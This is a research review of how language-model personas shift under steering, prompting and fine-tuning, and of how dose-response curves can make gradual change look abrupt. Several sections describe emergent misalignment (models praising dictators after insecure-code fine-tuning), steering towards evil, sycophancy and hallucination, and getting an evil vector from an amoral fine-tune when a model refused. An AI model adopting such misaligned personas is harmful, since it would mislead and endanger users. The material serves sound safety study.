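# Gradual and Abrupt Persona Change in Language Models under Steering, Prompting and Fine-Tuning

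## Personas and the three ways of pushing on them

A language model's persona is a consistent pattern of traits, values and self-description that it displays across many replies. Most chatbots nearly always show the persona of a helpful AI assistant, but the same network can produce other personas, and researchers know several ways to push it from one towards another. They know less about how the persona changes as the push gets stronger.

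In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B, a language model from Alibaba, that it was a debugger, and then asked for its name. The reply was the usual one, that it was Qwen, a large-scale language model. When they asked again while shifting the model's internal state away from the assistant character, the reply was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With a stronger shift, it was C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code.

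These could be three separate characters, each replacing the last. They could also be three points on one scale from very assistant-like to not at all, with replies that are half Qwen and half Alex Carter at the strengths in between. We can't tell which from this example, because Lu and colleagues selected one reply per strength as an illustration, and a second try at the same strength might have given another name, or Qwen again. Not everything changes, since Alex Carter and C-17 both write code, as instructed.

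### Where the default assistant persona comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Many kinds of people appear in these documents, including characters in novels, politicians giving speeches and strangers arguing on forums, so predicting the text well requires some understanding of how different people talk and what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the network to an author who has to model the characters in a story.

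In post-training, developers adjust the network further using curated conversations, rewards based on human feedback, and sometimes a written specification of how the assistant should behave. The model then presents the same helpful and harmless AI character, called the default assistant persona, in almost every conversation. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines a character that pre-training had already made available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Whether or not they are right about its origin, the persona exists in the behavioural sense, as a pattern across replies.

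On that definition, one reply is not a persona. Lu and colleagues steered the same model in two different roles. As a secretary, it produced the name Evelyn Carter, and as a nutritionist, it produced Dr. Elara Quinn, who also had over a decade of experience. If these replies share a stable persona, it is probably something like "human professional with a long career", and the model makes up a new name each time.

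### Probabilities, tokens and activations

A language model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce many different replies.

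In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that at any point in a conversation there is a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, and each new token narrows it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot has no fixed object and generates answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that is also consistent with all the earlier answers.

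Suppose that after the words "My name is" the model gives "Qwen" a probability of 0.7 and "Alex" a probability of 0.3. About thirty of every hundred replies will then come from Alex, and each of those will probably stay Alex throughout, because the name is now part of the text that every later token has to fit. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in attacks on safety training, where a reply that starts by agreeing to a harmful request tends to carry on agreeing. So the probability of Alex can rise gradually from 0.3 to 0.4 without any reply looking like a mixture of Qwen and Alex.

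To turn text into next-token probabilities, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These differ for every text, unlike the weights, which are numbers set by training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The network is a stack of layers, and for each token it passes a long list of numbers, a vector, from one layer to the next. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the total at the top layer. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, works with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector. We can treat such a vector as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space and talk about directions in that space, including one that leads from assistant-like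 replies to other kinds.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering acts on the activations directly. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to the residual stream while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. To find v, researchers collect two contrasting sets of replies, average the activations over each set and subtract:

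v = mean(h over replies with the trait) − mean(h over replies without it)

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with only the name of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description. An automated pipeline then writes prompts that elicit replies with and without the trait. Lu and colleagues used a broader contrast to compute the vector behind Alex Carter. They took the average activation of the default assistant and subtracted the average over a large set of role-played characters. The resulting vector points towards the assistant, so they pushed in the opposite direction to steer the model away from the assistant.

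The coefficient α sets the strength of steering. At zero the model is unchanged, and α can take any positive or negative value, so steering can be adjusted more finely than prompting or fine-tuning. But a given value of α means little outside its own experiment. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", multiplied it by a coefficient and added it at only some token positions. Lu and colleagues scaled their vectors to the average length of the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and added them at every token. A coefficient of 2 would therefore be a different intervention in each experiment. Even within one experiment, the added vector grows in proportion to α, but later layers are nonlinear, so the text need not change proportionally.

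Prompting changes the text that the model has to continue, without changing the model's weights or arithmetic. One form is the role instruction, like the sentence that made Qwen a debugger. That opening example combined a fixed role instruction with a rising steering coefficient. A role instruction is either present or absent, so it is hard to vary gradually. Anthropic got around this by writing series of instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The instructions in each series have an order, but there is no unit for measuring the differences between them.

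The other form uses shots, which are worked examples of a behaviour placed in the prompt. The pressure rises with the number of shots. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used up to 128. In each shot, the user asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the assistant answers Yes or No as a narcissist, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. The in-character answer is Yes for half the statements and No for the other half, so a model that always answers Yes does not score well. Shots can also push a model towards the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues note that Askell and co-workers (2021) used a prompt with fourteen sample conversations to get helpful behaviour from a model.

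Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. At each training step, an algorithm takes a few examples and adjusts the weights slightly to make the replies in them more probable. The pressure is the number of steps. Researchers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and question each one. Nadaf, for instance, measured his models at six checkpoints over 375 steps. Step counts are as hard to compare across experiments as steering coefficients, because the size of each step depends on the learning rate and on how many examples go into it. Removing the steering vector or the shots restores the original model, but a fine-tuned model carries the change into every later conversation.

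Most of the experiments on persona change do not retrain all the weights. They use low-rank adapters, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The original weights stay frozen, and next to a weight matrix W the method places two thin matrices, A and B, which are the only parts that training may alter. For an input x the output becomes

y = Wx + BAx

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix W has about 26 million frozen weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 328,000 trainable weights and a rank-1 adapter has 10,240. Practitioners usually start A with small random numbers and B with zeros (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so that the adapter contributes nothing before training begins. Step zero is then exactly the original model, which is convenient for plotting behaviour against training.

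*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares the two sizes, rank 1 and rank 32, on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nadaf used. The rank-1 case has a close relation to steering. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the extra term is b multiplied by the number a·x. The adapter adds one fixed direction, as a steering vector does, except that training has chosen the direction and the strength varies with the input. (Adapters also have a scaling factor that papers write as α. It has nothing to do with the steering coefficient.)

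Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the original case, which Nadaf retells, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

### How researchers measure a persona

To plot persona against pressure, one needs a number for persona, and there are several to choose from.

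The most common instrument is a judge model, a second language model that follows scoring instructions to give each reply a score or a label. Trait scores typically run from 0 (absent) to 100 (strong). For emergent misalignment, Nadaf's judge scores alignment and coherence separately from 0 to 100, and a reply counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The coherence condition keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of sampled replies that meet both conditions. Laboratories differ in the details. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) requires coherence above 50, uses a different judge, and excludes refusals and replies that consist of code from the total. Because of such differences, two published rates can differ even when the models behave alike. Judges are also less precise than their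 scales suggest. Nadaf's used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so by his account a misalignment rate based on a cut-off at 30 mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score.

Another approach skips the written reply and reads the probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues ask their Yes/No questions and take the probability that the model gives to the in-character answer. Nadaf does something similar for longer text. He takes a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question, of matched length, and computes how probable the model finds each:

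M = mean log p(misaligned answer) − mean log p(aligned answer)

This margin M picks up changes too small to show in a few hundred sampled replies. It can also rise only because the aligned answer has become less probable, while the probability of the misaligned one hasn't changed, so Nadaf reports the two halves separately where he can. Because M compares only two fixed answers, Yes and No, it can't show whether the model would have said something in between.

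Projection measures the model's internal activations instead. The projection of an activation vector h onto a direction v is h·v / |v|, which is how far h lies along v. Lu and colleagues average it over all the tokens of a reply to track how assistant-like the model's internal state is during a conversation. This is informative when the model isn't steered, but steering makes it harder to interpret. Adding αv at a layer raises the projection there by exactly α|v|, so a plot of projection against α is a straight line regardless of how the text changes.

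The last measure is self-description, which the opening example used. Lu and colleagues asked five questions: who are you, what is your name, where did you come from, are you a large language model, and are you role-playing? A judge model sorted the answers. Any mention of having been made by an AI company counts as the assistant, and a plausible human name counts as a human character. A name like Echo counts as a nonhuman character unless the reply is esoteric, which is a separate category. Other labels cover nonsense and replies that waver between being an AI and not being one. By these rules, Alex Carter is human, and C-17 would probably be classed as esoteric because of the prayers. The questions cover only identity, so a model that calls itself Alex Carter may still give the same careful debugging advice that Qwen would have given.

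## How to tell a blend, a mixture and a flip apart in the data

Researchers usually present persona change as a dose-response curve, which plots a measure of the persona against the strength of the steering, prompting or fine-tuning. Each point is an average over many replies, and quite different sets of replies can have the same average. So the curve's shape, smooth or sudden, doesn't establish whether the model passed through blends of two personas or flipped from one to the other.

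### Three things that can change

Steering, prompting or fine-tuning can change the model's internal state, the probability of each kind of reply, and the content of a single reply. Any of these may change gradually while another changes abruptly.

The probability of Alex, for instance, can rise gradually while every reply still comes entirely from Qwen or entirely from Alex. Now suppose that each increase in a steering vector's coefficient makes all the replies slightly more sarcastic. The content changes gradually, but a judge that labels each reply as either sarcastic or not will label almost none of them sarcastic at one coefficient and almost all of them sarcastic at a slightly higher one, once the usual tone passes the judge's threshold.

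Something close to the Alex case happens when a model changes language. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, strengthened a single neuron in Qwen3-4B, and the output switched from English to Chinese. In Liu's experiments the activation vector turned smoothly towards a neuron's direction as the dose rose. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they line up, followed

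cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

where g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original activation vector. Language switches and similar harmless ones came at a cosine of about 0.3, when the added vector was roughly a third as long as the original.

The internal state may not always move this smoothly through the later layers. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), activations sit in preferred regions of activation space, called basins, which differ between languages. Steering changed the language more effectively when the experimenters set the strength for each activation, so that it landed in the neighbouring basin, than when they used one fixed strength. If personas also have basins, the state could move abruptly between them even though the added vector grows steadily, but the steering test covered only languages.

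Many steering experiments record only the probability of a kind of reply. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), for example, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model labeled each one yes or no for whether a concept such as "evil" or "joy" was present. The share of yes labels is a good estimate of how likely the concept is to appear, but it doesn't show whether the replies were mildly or thoroughly evil.

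### The same mean from different replies

Suppose the mean trait score at some coefficient is 50 out of 100. Every reply might score close to 50, which is what a blend would produce, or half the replies might score 5 and the other half 95, which is a mixture.

The mean curves of a blend and a mixture can also be identical. If a share p of the replies scores 95 and the rest score 5, the mean is 5 + 90p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the mean traces the same line as a blend that moves from 5 to 95, so the averages can't separate them. The standard deviation can, since at the midpoint it is 45 in case B and might be 5 in case A. A histogram of the scores is better still, because it has one hump in case A and two in case B. The midpoint is the best place to look, because near either end almost all the replies in case B are of one kind.

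A flip takes a smaller increase in pressure than a gradual mixture does. If every reply scores 5 at a steering coefficient of 1.0 and 95 at 1.1, the model has flipped, even though at 1.05 half its replies may well score 5 and half 95. No natural cutoff separates a flip from a gradual mixture, so a paper that reports a flip should give the range over which the share of high-scoring replies rose from, say, 10% to 90%, and compare it with the whole range tested.

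Pooling replies in a histogram can also make a flip look like a mixture. Experimenters usually pool replies to many questions, and the replies to one question may flip at a steering coefficient of 1 while those to another flip at 2. At 1.5, the pooled scores form two humps, although the model answers any single question in only one way. Plotting each question separately would reveal the individual flips.

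A score of 50 is also ambiguous. The judge might give it to a reply that combines two personas, to one that starts as the assistant and ends as someone else, or to a bland reply with little of either, so someone has to read the replies to tell these apart. Some judges give a few scores far more often than others, which could create humps in the data that don't reflect real clusters among the replies. Nadaf's judge used about ten different alignment scores, but it gave either 20 or 30 to more than four fifths of 2,100 replies from a fine-tuned model.

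### Cut-offs that make a steady change look sudden

Suppose the replies are blends. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the mean rises by 10 points with each dose, and a reply counts as changed if it scores above 70.

| Dose | Mean score | Replies counted as changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 60 | 16% |
| 3 | 70 | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 84% |
| 5 | 90 | 98% |

The mean rises steadily, but the share of changed replies goes from 16% to 84% in two steps and hardly changes before or after them. With a standard deviation of 3, the shares at doses 2, 3 and 4 would be 0.04%, 50% and 99.96%, which would look like a switch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a binary measure P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score and τ is a threshold, can change sharply even when the distribution of Z shifts smoothly.

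The misalignment rate, which uses a cut-off at an alignment score of 30, has the same property. In a steering experiment, Nadaf added a vector associated with reckless personas to an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at increasing strengths and collected 700 replies at each strength.

| Steering coefficient | Mean alignment score | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 90.9 | 0.3% |
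| 0.20 | 79.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 61.5 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 38.8 | 45.4% |

By 0.20 the mean had already fallen by 14 points, while the misalignment rate had reached only 5.6%. Someone who saw only the rates would probably date the start of the change too late. (A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned replies at any of these strengths.)

At 0.25, about a fifth of the replies scored below 30, so the rest must have averaged around 70 or more to bring the mean up to 61.5. That rules out a tight cluster of blends. Each question could have produced a mixture of replies, or the replies could have changed on some questions and not on others.

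The coherence condition can also distort the curve. At a coefficient of 0.50, only 4.7% of the replies were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. Yet the misalignment rate dropped to 5.4%, which could be mistaken for recovery.

Coarse scoring makes the cut-off matter even more. If the judge gives nine tenths of a model's replies a score of 30 and the rest a score of 20, the mean is 29 and the misalignment rate is 10%. If the proportions reverse, the mean falls only to 21 but the rate jumps to 90%. Nadaf therefore made mean alignment his main judged measure in the experiments where he examined the scores.

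### The argument about emergent abilities

The same issue came up earlier in research on how language models improve with size. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the steepness often came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, errors are independent, and an answer counts as correct only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy rises through 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The curve bends more for longer answers. With few test questions, low accuracies also come out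 as exactly zero, so the small models appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rise became smooth. When they kept the strict metric but added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict metrics. They also created an artificial jump by counting an image as reconstructed only if a small network's error fell below a cut-off. They concluded that some of the published jumps seemed to be products of the analysis, but did not rule out real ones.

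Other researchers found abrupt changes that survive a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy, but performance climbed gradually after it, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, names several tasks, including modular arithmetic, that remain discontinuous under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) instead looks for several continuous measures that jump at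 the same moment, which a badly chosen metric would not explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The response that applies best to personas comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle numbers longer than those in training and one that hadn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Similarly, if a model's replies fall into two groups and the share in each group changes gradually as pressure increases, the replies are a mixture.

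Zhao and colleagues then reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero. With 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% all scored around chance or better. The clusters persisted when the researchers used a continuous loss, and Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far scores are from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. The same test would work on judge scores at the midpoint of a persona curve. The result also limits what can be concluded from a smooth metric, because a mixture of two distinct characters would also produce a smoothly rising probability.

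### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Researchers often describe the probability of a new persona with a logistic curve:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the pressure, k is the steepness, and x₀ is the transition point, where the new persona is as probable as the old one. The curve is S-shaped. But if we take the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by the probability of the alternative, we get a straight line:

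log(P / (1 − P)) = k(x − x₀)

A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities so that the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores. If each unit of pressure adds the same amount to this difference, the probability follows a logistic curve. For example, if "Qwen" has a probability of 0.7 and "Alex" 0.3, the log-odds of "Alex" are about −0.85. Adding 0.85 to the log-odds makes the names equally likely, and adding 3 more raises the probability of "Alex" to about 0.95.

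Equal changes in log-odds can look very different in a sample of replies. Moving from −8 to −4 raises the probability from 0.03% to 1.8%, so the expected number of Alexes in 200 replies goes from practically none to about four. Moving from −2 to 2 raises the expected number from 24 to 176. A steady rise in log-odds can therefore seem to have no effect for a long time and then suddenly change most of the replies. Nadaf's margin, a difference of log-probabilities, can show the early part of such a change.

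The probit transform straightens curves in a similar way. It converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so the 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% in the example with the cut-off become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which rise steadily again. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the domain they were trained on. After the transform, the points from five models fell close to a straight line for each of 14 pairs of domains. Suppose such a line has slope 1 and intercept −1. When the rate inside the domain goes from 16% to 50% to 84%, the rate outside goes from 2% to 16% to 50%. In percentages, the outside rate rises by less than the inside rate at first and then by the same amount, but on the probit scale both rise by 1 each time.

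Changing the horizontal scale matters just as much, particularly for shots. Suppose the odds of the new persona are N/16 after N shots. Then 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots give probabilities of 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. These points form an S that is steepest in the middle on a logarithmic axis, where each fourfold increase takes up the same width, but on an ordinary axis the curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens. Whether the change looks sudden therefore depends on which axis researchers choose when they fit curves to many-shot prompts. A true break in the curve would remain under any continuous stretching of the axis.

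### Steep curves, jumps and two stable states

A logistic curve with steepness k goes from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4/k. With k = 50 that range is less than 0.1, so an experimenter who tests coefficients in steps of 0.5 will see 0% at one and 100% at the next. Smaller steps around the transition would show the proportions in between if the curve is smooth, but at a true discontinuity the gap would remain however small the steps. Each step also needs enough replies, because a persona with a probability of 1% is absent from 60% of samples of 50 replies.

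One reason to expect a smooth curve under steering is that the network's operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the coefficient only slightly changes the probability of any given reply. Models that send each token to only a few of their subnetworks are an exception. Software that always picks the most probable token can still produce a jump, because the output changes completely when the leading token falls from 50.1% to 49.9% and another overtakes it. Examples in a prompt and training steps come in whole numbers, so for those we can only ask how much one more example or step can change the model's replies.

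Two stable states are something different again. A light switch rests at on or off, and a push too weak to move it from one to the other leaves it where it was. Researchers in several fields use the cusp model for systems of this kind, and *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research* lists its signs: a distribution with two humps, sudden jumps, a middle region that the system can't occupy, and a delay between the transitions. In the model a state Y changes over time according to

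dY/dt = a + bY − Y³

where a is the pressure and b controls whether the system can split into two states. If b is zero or negative, each value of a has one resting state, and Y follows the pressure smoothly. Set b to 3, and there are two stable states whenever a lies between −2 and 2. As the pressure rises from a low level, Y stays on the lower branch until a reaches 2, and then jumps from −1 to 2. When the pressure falls again, Y stays on the upper branch until a reaches −2. At a = 0 the system can be in either state, depending on where it came from. This dependence on history is hysteresis.

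Two humps in the distribution of replies are not enough to establish a flip. They also appear when the model draws each reply at random from a fixed distribution, with equal odds of Qwen or Alex, although such a system has no memory. Distinguishing the four outcomes requires several tests.

| What happens | Replies at the midpoint | Finer steps in pressure | Lowering the pressure again |
|---|---|---|---|
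| Blend | One cluster of intermediate replies | The cluster moves a little each time | Same curve in reverse |
| Gradual mixture | Two clusters | The proportions shift a little each time | Same curve in reverse |
| Flip on a steep smooth curve | Two clusters, in a narrow range | Intermediate proportions appear | Same curve in reverse |
| Two stable states | One cluster or the other, depending on history | The jump remains | The old persona returns only at a lower pressure |

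### Raising the pressure and lowering it again

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter raises the pressure in steps, lowers it through the same steps, and compares the two curves. The area between them measures how much the response depends on history. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) applied this test to an agent that carried a simulated mood from one turn to the next. The area was 4.36 when the mood simply persisted and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. A control agent with no stored mood necessarily had an area of zero.

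Steering a model in a fresh conversation at each strength is like that control. The model's probabilities depend only on its weights, the text so far and the current coefficient, so the order in which the experimenter tries the coefficients can't affect them. Hysteresis requires something that carries over from one coefficient to the next, such as the text of a continuing conversation. Such feedback can make even a small network behave in complicated ways. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes loops in which a model's output is fed back as input, and traces how changing the steering strength shifts the points at which the loop's behaviour changes qualitatively.

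A proper test under steering would therefore raise and lower the coefficient within one conversation. If the model still answers as Alex Carter when the coefficient is back at zero, the obvious explanation is the earlier replies signed by Alex. To check this, the experimenter can give the same transcript to an unsteered model. If that model also answers as Alex, the text alone is enough to sustain the persona.

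Random variation can look like hysteresis, so the test needs a baseline. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) follows 30-step loops after an injection of text. It separates temporary movement from lasting escape and recommends subtracting the switching that occurs by chance. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two sentences of an agent's self-description, let it accumulate 50 memory items, and then restored the original sentences. The replies stayed nearly as far from the original ones as before. This could be hysteresis, with the memories preserving the change, but the paper also considers the possibility that any change to the context greatly alters the wording of replies. Editing the self-description alone had already put the replies at an edit distance of about 0.73 to 0.77 from the originals, so the memories could add little. Measuring persona would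 have been more informative than measuring wording.

Hysteresis is more plausible in fine-tuning because the weights retain the effects of earlier training, but the number of training steps can't be lowered to test for it. Shrinking a low-rank adapter's contribution to zero restores the original model exactly, so that can't test for hysteresis either. An experimenter could instead use the share of bad examples in the training data as the pressure, raising it in stages while training continues and then lowering it through the same stages.

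## Steering a single trait: what happens as the coefficient rises

In a coefficient sweep, researchers steer a model towards one trait at a series of strengths and score its replies at each. The trait usually gets stronger at first and then levels off, and at high coefficients the text stops making sense. Most published sweeps report only average scores, which are better evidence for this overall pattern than for how individual replies change.

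### How a sweep works

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, ran sweeps on two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the method Anthropic introduced in *Persona vectors*. They built the vector for a trait such as evil from five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to behave neutrally. Each of the ten prompts is combined with 20 questions, giving 200 replies. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the trait replies and for the neutral replies.

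Some researchers filter the replies before building a vector from them. To build an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of replies only if a judge model scored the altruistic one at 50 or above and the other below 50. Without a filter, replies in which the model did not follow its instructions would dilute the vector.

The next step is choosing a layer. Anthropic had tried every fourth layer, and Izawa and colleagues reused the layers it selected, such as layer 20 of Qwen's 28 for evil and sycophancy. The best layer for steering isn't necessarily the one where a trait is easiest to detect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B that predicted the model's choices between tasks best at layer 32, but steering along it controlled those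 choices best at layer 23. In a much larger Qwen model, a similar direction predicted the model's choices very accurately, yet steering along it hardly changed them.

Researchers then have to scale the vector. If they leave the difference of averages as it is, a coefficient of 1 has a natural meaning. Let m₀ be the average activation without the trait and m₁ the average with it, so that v = m₁ − m₀. For an activation that starts at m₀,

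m₀ + 1·v = m₁

m₀ + 3·v = m₁ + 2v

A coefficient of 1 moves the activation to the average for replies with the trait, while a coefficient of 3 moves it past that average by twice the original distance. Gilg and colleagues instead express the coefficient as a fraction of the average length of an activation vector, and use values of 0.1 or less in their Gemma experiments. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers sycophancy in a Gemma model with coefficients as large as 2,000.

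Finally, the researchers sample replies at each coefficient and score them. Izawa and colleagues combined their ten system prompts with 20 new questions to get 200 replies per trait, and repeated the process five times. GPT-4.1-mini gave each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence.

### What the sweeps found

Anthropic steered the same two models with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. Anthropic's summary gives sample replies, and researchers who reused the method show more of how the traits change as the coefficient rises.

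Izawa and colleagues found that steering reduced coherence whether they amplified a trait or suppressed it. For all six traits and both models they tested, coherence fell earlier and more steeply with amplification. They suggest that amplification pushes the model towards text unlike anything it normally produces, whereas suppression pushes it towards ordinary neutral replies.

Models can be steered far away from a trait before their text deteriorates. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models at coefficients up to 3. Trait expression fell below 6% in every case, and coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama, which reduced coherence to 40%. The unsteered models had shown these traits only 4% to 34% of the time, so there wasn't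 much to remove.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a wider range of behaviours and much stronger steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients.

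The kind of behaviour mattered, though Bas and Novak give two different rankings and don't reconcile them. In the sweep, archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates reached some of the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower. But in a comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and archetypes only 67.1. Public figures did badly in both rankings, averaging 51.4 under steering, against 89.1 when a prompt told the model whom to play. Bas and Novak attribute this to steering being able to strengthen a disposition but not supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. If so, raising the coefficient can make a model more neurotic or deceptive, but it is a poor way to produce a specific, knowledgeable character.

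They also found that building the vector from more examples let them steer harder before quality collapsed. The size of the gap between the positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with the trait score across the 50 behaviours (−0.045).

*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 study of small Llama models, steered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Adding a difference-of-averages vector gave the most consistent dose-response in both directions and raised mean judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering with a trained classifier's direction nor deleting a direction had a reliable effect at the same layers.

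Sun and Zhang's experiments had the model make decisions as well as write text. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered toward altruism with a coefficient of 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects, and coefficients below −2 made the model more generous again. Selfishness may therefore not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations.

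### Traits that resist steering

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at six steering coefficients from 0 to 2.5. They classified each trait by its score without steering and its gain, which is the score at 2.5 minus the score at 0, averaged over the layers they tried.

- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
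- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains less than that, or the researchers can't build a working vector for it.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. Exaggerated styles changed most: hyperbole rose 42 points and impoliteness 41. Traits of a competent assistant, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models and hardly changed. In gpt-oss-20b only 18 traits were steerable, and a vector for humour made the model 27 points less humorous.

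These labels are coarse. The gain compares only the two ends of the sweep, so a trait that peaked at a coefficient of 1 and had broken down by 2.5 would seem resistant to steering. Averaging over layers also lowers the gain if steering affects the trait at only one layer.

Zeng and colleagues couldn't build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b in the usual way because the model refused to write the evil examples. Instead, they obtained one from a public version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, and added that vector to the original model. At the best layer and a coefficient of 2.5, the mean evil score rose to 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4.

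That standard deviation is almost as large as it could be. For scores x between 0 and 100 with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

mean of x(100 − x) = μ(100 − μ) − σ² ≈ 392

Any reply scoring between 20 and 80 contributes at least 20 × 80 = 1,600 to this mean. At most about a quarter of the replies (392/1,600) can therefore have scored in that range, and the rest must have scored below 20 or above 80. So the model mostly gave a mixture of very evil and harmless replies rather than mildly evil ones throughout, although the scores pool many questions and some questions may have produced only one kind. Many of the harmless replies were probably refusals. Zeng and colleagues read the model's reasoning before it answers and found places where it flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course.

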